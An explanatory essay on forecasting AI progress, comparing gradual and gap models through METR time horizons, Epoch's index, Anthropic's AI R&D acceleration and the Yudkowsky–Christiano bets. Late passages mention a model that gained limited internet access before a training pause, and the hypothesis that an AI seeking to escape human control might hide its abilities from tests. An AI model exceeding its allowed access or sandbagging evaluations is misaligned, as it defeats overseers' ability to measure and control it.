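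The average stays smooth only if the tests don't depend on the same missing ability, as with the thousand jobs whose thresholds AI reaches at different times. The index's steady rise since 2024 is good evidence that no common obstacle has held back the skills these tests cover.

The index is much less informative about skills that no model has. A test on which every model scores zero cannot show which model is better, so it does not help place models on the scale. Current AI could lack an ability that all valuable future work requires, and no model's score on the index would be lower as a result.

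### A forecast that progress would level off

The exponential trend may be a series of S-curves, each about to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani published this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025.

They first fitted a single S-curve, or sigmoid, which grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and then levels off. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve but placed the inflection point far in the future.

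A second model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the quality of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the quality of later training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The fitted curves have their inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough adds a third factor.

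Ge and colleagues also prove that if capability is a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point and flattens after the last. In between, each component that levels off lowers the coefficient of x by about one, so with three components growth goes from e^(3x) to e^(2x) to e^x and then stops. In this version, percentage growth can only slow. The acceleration of 2024 has to come from a component added later, and the fitted model treats reasoning as that component.

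The statistical case for the sigmoid was weak from the outset. Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their squared errors in the horizon itself, which average 27 for the simple sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. But a curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 5 is off by a factor of two and adds only 25 to the sum of squared errors, so the comparison depends mostly on the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives an error of a factor of two the same weight whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it, and that their model has more parameters. METR objects that tiny changes in data from the early part of an S-curve can move its predicted ceiling enormously.

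Later models have gone well past the ceiling of the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old task set, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so a sigmoid with its inflection point in June would level off between three and five hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of about 17 hours.

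The product model predicted more growth, but apparently not enough. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a horizon of about six hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. The reasoning term can at most double after its midpoint, so the model's ceiling would be around 12 hours unless base models still had much to add. METR's warning about long horizons makes it uncertain how far the prediction fell short. But Epoch's index, which does not depend on METR's long tasks, was still rising in November.

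Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a competing hypothesis and called continued exponential growth plausible. Although the predicted date was wrong, smooth exponential growth may still depend on new components arriving in time, which was their underlying point. The arrival of reasoning models is the best recent test of this.

### Reasoning training as a test case

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. The training rewards attempts that reach a correct answer.

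One interpretation is that a new idea, reasoning training, kept progress going when the earlier approach was yielding smaller gains. Since September 2024, models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year on Epoch's index, while the frontier has improved by 14. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024, a rate of 6 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 144 by November 2026. Reasoning models reached that level in March 2025.

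The rate of 6 points a year probably underestimates how far the old approach could have gone. Developers moved their researchers and computing power to reasoning models, so part of the slowdown came from a stall in inputs. Returns on the old approach had fallen, but 6 points a year is still well above zero, so developers had not reached a gap.

A weaker version of reasoning was already useful two years before o1, since researchers had found by 2022 that a language model answers better if a prompt asks it to write out its steps. Epoch AI places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and says only that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. METR's data show a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

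AI Impacts measures discontinuities by how far an advance runs ahead of the previous trend, and counts only those at least ten years ahead. By that method, OpenAI's o1 was about 13 months ahead. It scored 142.7 in December 2024, about 12.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months earlier, a gain that would have taken 19 months at the previous rate of 8 points a year. The next models made smaller gains, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 144.6 and o3 scoring 147.1.

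Reasoning training therefore fits the gradual model better than the gap model. It was useful immediately, worked with existing AI models, and sped up progress more than it produced a one-time jump in capability. But the gradual model also requires a continuing supply of such ideas, which one success doesn't guarantee. Part of the faster pace could also be temporary. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of developers' computing power, so the amount it used could grow very quickly. Once it takes a large share, that amount can only grow as fast as the total.

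### How much of AI research AI now does

In the gradual model, each system also helps to build the next. Anthropic began publishing measurements of this in September 2026. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of the work it had done each month. The scale, which Epoch devised, runs from 0 for no AI to 5 for full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result.

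According to Globaia, Claude led 1 percent of the work in March 2026, then 3, 12, 14 and 22 percent in the next four months, and 26 percent in August. By then Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

Anthropic rated its own automation with its own model, Claude, so the ratings needed checking. When the company compared them with ratings by its staff, the two matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude's ratings are at least as consistent as people's. The ratings measure who does the work, so they don't show how much faster it gets done.

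### Whether it makes progress faster

METR examined that question inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and it interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's own version of Epoch's index, on which Anthropic's best models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

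Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It considers any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they can explain how long it has lasted (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

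The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, its curve would steepen even if the frontier moved at a constant speed. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. The public index has risen 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with a usual 14, which gives a similar acceleration of about 1.4 times for the whole industry.

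The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. According to Globaia's summary, the newsletter Scheme argues that a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. This disagreement is reasonable, because there has been only one year of faster growth, with only a few models at the end of it.

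Naam also cites a challenge from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR had more information than outside economists about what went into each model, but readers can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts this drawback but says the details would show competitors how to go faster.

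In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that a doubling of overall progress would mean AI speeds up the researchers themselves about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

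Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

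### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI research makes two years' progress at the old rate in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the difference. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was still below twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR then calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

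On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic has therefore forecast a sustained doubling without claiming to have observed one, and it has not published most of the forecasts.

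### Progress on work that is harder to check

Most of these measurements use tasks with clear answers. Naam compares them with records of real work inside Google and OpenAI, where models succeed 80 percent of the time only at tasks of about 9 minutes and 16 minutes, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR's horizon are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

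Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while someone who knows the project well may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work, which METR also finds when it scores results as a whole instead of with an automatic check. As in the 100-step task, an unreliable assistant can still save time, so short horizons at 80 percent reliability don't contradict a large acceleration. But they are a reason not to use benchmark horizons to predict when people will no longer need to check the work.

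METR's November tests measured some of the judgment that AI research requires. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Ord suggested that AI might plateau on work whose results no program can check, and choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are both work of this kind. But a score of zero on one new test is weak evidence of a plateau. The best model scored half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and six months later that test was nearly two-thirds solved. ARC-AGI-3 differs in that a program can score it instantly, while a developer who wants better evaluation designs has to wait for experts to read them.

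## What observations would favour each model

An observation favours the gradual model or the gap model only if that model gave it a higher probability beforehand than the other did. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the worlds Christiano and Yudkowsky predict look the same until AI kills everyone in Yudkowsky's, so earlier observations would do little to distinguish their forecasts. The gap model is easier to test than Yudkowsky's forecast because it predicts that progress will stall before it jumps.

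| What to observe | Gradual model | Gap model |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier trend | Rises for as long as inputs grow | Goes flat at some level although inputs keep growing, and may jump later |
| Revenue from intermediate systems | Grows with each new system and helps to pay for the next | Levels off once customers have adopted the last system before the gap |
| Size of single innovations | Months of progress at the usual rate, or a few years at most | At least one may bring many years of progress |
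| Best system compared with second best | A lead of months | Rivals catch up during the stall, then the first to cross may lead by years |
| AI's help with AI research | Spreads step by step to most of the work | Stops short of the work needed to cross, and may rise abruptly afterwards |

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, cites a long-running Stanford study's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way". This is weak evidence for the gap model, because a product can sell well and still earn less than its maker is spending on the next one. It would be stronger evidence if customers stopped paying extra for new systems that still scored higher on tests.

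If capability advances by jumps, the best system's lead should shrink at a gap, as rivals catch up with the stalled leader, and then grow when the first company crosses it. In late 2026, no company had a lead clear enough for reviewers to agree on the best model. Zvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

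AI's help with research has grown as the gradual model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. A gap would show up as a success rate that stops rising on the weakest kinds of work while the average still improves.

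Yudkowsky argued that AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or even an hour, before becoming great at it. OpenAI's figures show seven months of partial and growing help, which counts against a very short intermediate stage, unless he would say that AI has not yet reached mediocrity.

If AI's help is making progress accelerate, observers may be slow to notice. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive at random times, each making the next one likely to come sooner. It derives a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish this from a steady rate. If each improvement is worth 10 percent, the formula and the paper's illustrative settings give about 29 for a 5 percent chance of error either way. On average, seeing that many takes about 11 of the 17 months before growth in the model becomes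 infinite. A real observer would need longer, because the formula assumes the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement.

### An illustrative calculation of the odds

Bayes' rule determines how far an observation should move someone's opinion. The odds favouring one model over the other after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the observation was under the first model than under the second. The numbers below are invented.

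Suppose someone starts with a 25 percent probability for the gap model, or odds of 1 to 3. A year without progress is six times as likely under the gap model as under the gradual model, so one such year moves the odds to 2 to 1. A year of on-trend progress is 1.5 times as likely under the gradual model, so four such years favour the gradual model by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

| Years observed | Odds for the gap model | Probability of the gap model |
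|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One flat year | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Four years on trend | 1 to 15 | 6% |
| Four years on trend, then a flat one | 2 to 5 | 28% |

One flat year outweighs four good ones because flat years are rare under the gradual model. If every year is either flat or on trend, these ratios imply that a flat year has a 37.5 percent chance under the gap model and about a 6 percent chance under the gradual model. The 6 percent covers years when inputs fail. If inputs failed often enough to raise that chance to 25 percent, a flat year would be only 1.5 times likelier under the gap model and would move the odds of the gap model against the gradual model from 1:3 to 1:2.

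The multiplication also treats each year as independent evidence, which overstates how strong the evidence is. A single good idea can produce several years of progress, and a second flat year often has the same cause as the first.

### Levels that nobody has reached

The record of smooth progress covers only the levels AI has already passed, which is the main limit on what it can prove. The factor of 1.5 a year assumes a gap was as likely to appear in the years of smooth progress as in any others.

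Suppose instead that the gap model puts one gap somewhere on a path of ten levels, with equal probability at each, and that AI has passed the first four smoothly. Under that model, the chance of getting this far without meeting the gap was 60 percent, so odds of 1 to 3 on the gap model fall only to 1 to 5. Someone who always expected the gap to lie above the human level has no reason to change their mind.

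*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the forecaster to a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau. It argues that even if there were three cliffs along the way, the traveller would need positive evidence to claim that a huge cliff lies just out of sight. This argument is good for the next mile but weaker over longer distances. At three cliffs per thousand miles, the chance of meeting at least one is about 0.3 percent in the next mile and about 95 percent in the next thousand. Both figures should be lower for the essay's cliff, which is bigger than any before it. Nobody knows how many miles lie between current AI and superintelligence.

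A smooth fall in loss or perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) doesn't show which abilities come next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), a secondary report, gives scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. (Perplexity itself can't fall below 1, so these scores are presumably on a logarithmic scale.) OpenAI links the three levels to fluent chat, useful step-by-step reasoning, and large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. It could make those links only after testing the models, and the scores don't show what a model at 0.7 will be able to do.

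Christiano responded to this kind of objection by saying he would predict gradual change in any measure his opponents named, including jobs done and money earned. That is a fair challenge, and people who expect a jump ought to accept it.

Those who expect a sudden arrival don't claim to know what lies beyond current AI capabilities. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "It isn't clear." It says that small adjustments to current methods may be enough, and that if important obstacles do remain, nobody knows how long people will take to overcome them.

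### Telling a gap from an input stall

The simplest way to rule out a stall in inputs as the cause of a plateau is to plot computing power, data and skilled work beside the capability curve. A more direct test is to vary one input and see whether more of it still improves capability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stays nearly the same while the amount of computation varies. In both families, estimated time horizons rose with computation along similar, roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The lines bent a little at the top. This may reflect a shortage of training text rather than falling returns, since the largest Llama model had learned from no more text than the smaller ones, and correcting for this improved the fit.

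During a stall, a company could compare its larger models with its smaller ones. If the larger models still did better, returns would be above zero, and more computing power would restart progress. If ten times the computation brought no improvement, and neither did new data and methods, the company would have good reason to think it had reached a gap. The same result at several companies would be much stronger evidence, since one company may be making a mistake.

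The test is worth running early because a gap can cause inputs to stall. Investors who see no progress stop paying, and a few years later spending is low and capability is flat. By then, only the order of events can help distinguish whether a gap or a lack of spending stopped progress.

Many forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow around 2030. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few chips immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four or five. At its earlier rate of growth, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move that date to about 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding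 also can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the effect of such a slowdown by assuming that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. OpenAI's own spending projections imply that computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the researchers' model, this slowdown alone, without any gap, delays a 50 percent time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and delays the same horizon at 80 percent reliability by seven years.

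Their model predicts that if growth in computing power halved, Epoch's index should rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14, using the rule of thumb that links the index to time horizons. A rise of zero would therefore be evidence for a gap, but a rise of 7 points would not. This test is rough, because the model assumes that computing power limits research and that researchers' labour does not. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that other inputs matter as well.

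The slowdown isn't certain, and it had hardly begun by 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that computing power, investment and energy use will keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most likely reasons for a change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to perhaps 12 by the end of 2027, which is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from threefold. OpenAI also planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If capability stopped improving in 2027 despite this growth, a shortage of computing power would be a poor explanation.

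A developer can also stop an input by pausing training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them had gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index would rise about 0.4 points in 11 days, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

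A longer pause by every leading company would show up in the capability curve, and it could easily mislead anyone who looked only at that curve. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to push models past a set perplexity until safety monitoring catches up. Capability might then stay flat for a year while chips kept accumulating in data centres. When training resumed, companies could use all of those chips at once for new models. The curve would show a stall followed by a jump, as it would if there had been a gap, even though returns had never fallen.

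Capability can also appear flat while inputs are still growing and still producing returns. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that wanted to escape human control might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In that case, the test that varies computation would also give the wrong result, because a larger model could hide more of its ability than a smaller one.

### What the length of a stall says about its end

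One reader of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano complained that both had neglected a third possibility, that AI would hit a major obstacle and plateau for a while. The complaint was largely fair, because they argued mostly about whether progress would be smooth or sudden. In reply, another participant thought a lull would surprise Yudkowsky less than Christiano, because Yudkowsky expects missing insights to arrive irregularly. Someone who expected smoother progress pointed out that lulls are easier to produce than spurts, because slower growth in investment is enough for a lull, while a spurt requires investment to grow quickly from an already high level.

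The reader also noticed a problem with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would have little economic effect before it became overwhelmingly powerful. If capability plateaued at a high level for a long time, companies would have time to sell the AI they had. Even if most governments blocked it, some country would let it into its economy, and others would have to follow.

How long a plateau has lasted may not help to predict when it will end. In the model by Li and colleagues, the wait for the next improvement is memoryless, meaning that the chance of an improvement next month doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. If the rate of improvement is known, a plateau that has lasted five years has the same expected time left as one that has lasted five days.

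In practice nobody knows the rate at which an obstacle will be overcome, and a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be easy, taking 2 years on average, or hard, taking 20. The expected wait at the start is 11 years. After 4 years without success, the obstacle has about an 86 percent chance of being hard, and the expected time left has risen to about 17 years. Li and colleagues find an extreme version of this effect, in which the average wait for explosive growth is infinite even though such growth is certain to come. This can happen when the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research is uncertain and may be close to zero.

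If crossing a gap takes a known amount of work, each year of work brings the crossing a year closer. A series of hidden steps has a similar effect, because researchers may have completed several of them after years of waiting. A long stall is encouraging when researchers can count the parts they have finished, and discouraging when they are waiting for an idea and have no sign of progress.

### The olympiad bet

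Christiano and Yudkowsky registered one forecast on which they disagreed. In November 2021 they discussed whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* required that an AI built before the contest be capable of a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem.

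In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's statement that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question paid out for "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under his post.

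Yudkowsky won and earned one bit of credit under the agreed scoring, because he had assigned twice Christiano's probability to an AI winning gold. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned an eighth of a bit. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and the stakes were small because their forecasts were close.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Bayes' rule gives a similar figure, 46 percent, if the odds double, but this assumes that the olympiad forecasts followed from the two views of takeoff, which they hardly did. Christiano wrote in the same post that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and it mattered little to the economy, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress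 is continuous in crowded fields.

AI's path to gold fits the gradual model fairly well. An AI had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, in July 2024, so a slightly worse version came first, as Christiano's general argument predicts, though he had underestimated the speed of progress. Later results in mathematics came even faster. Li and colleagues mention 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three of which it withdrew a day later because of a sign error. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A single proof always looks like a jump because a theorem is either proved or not, so the easier results of the preceding months are better evidence of how the ability grew.

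Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would test their disagreement more directly. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely under Christiano's model than under his own, including the world economy doubling within four years and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. Christiano offered a bet that Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. He admitted the bet was unsatisfying because Yudkowsky was unlikely to collect until just before the end of the world.
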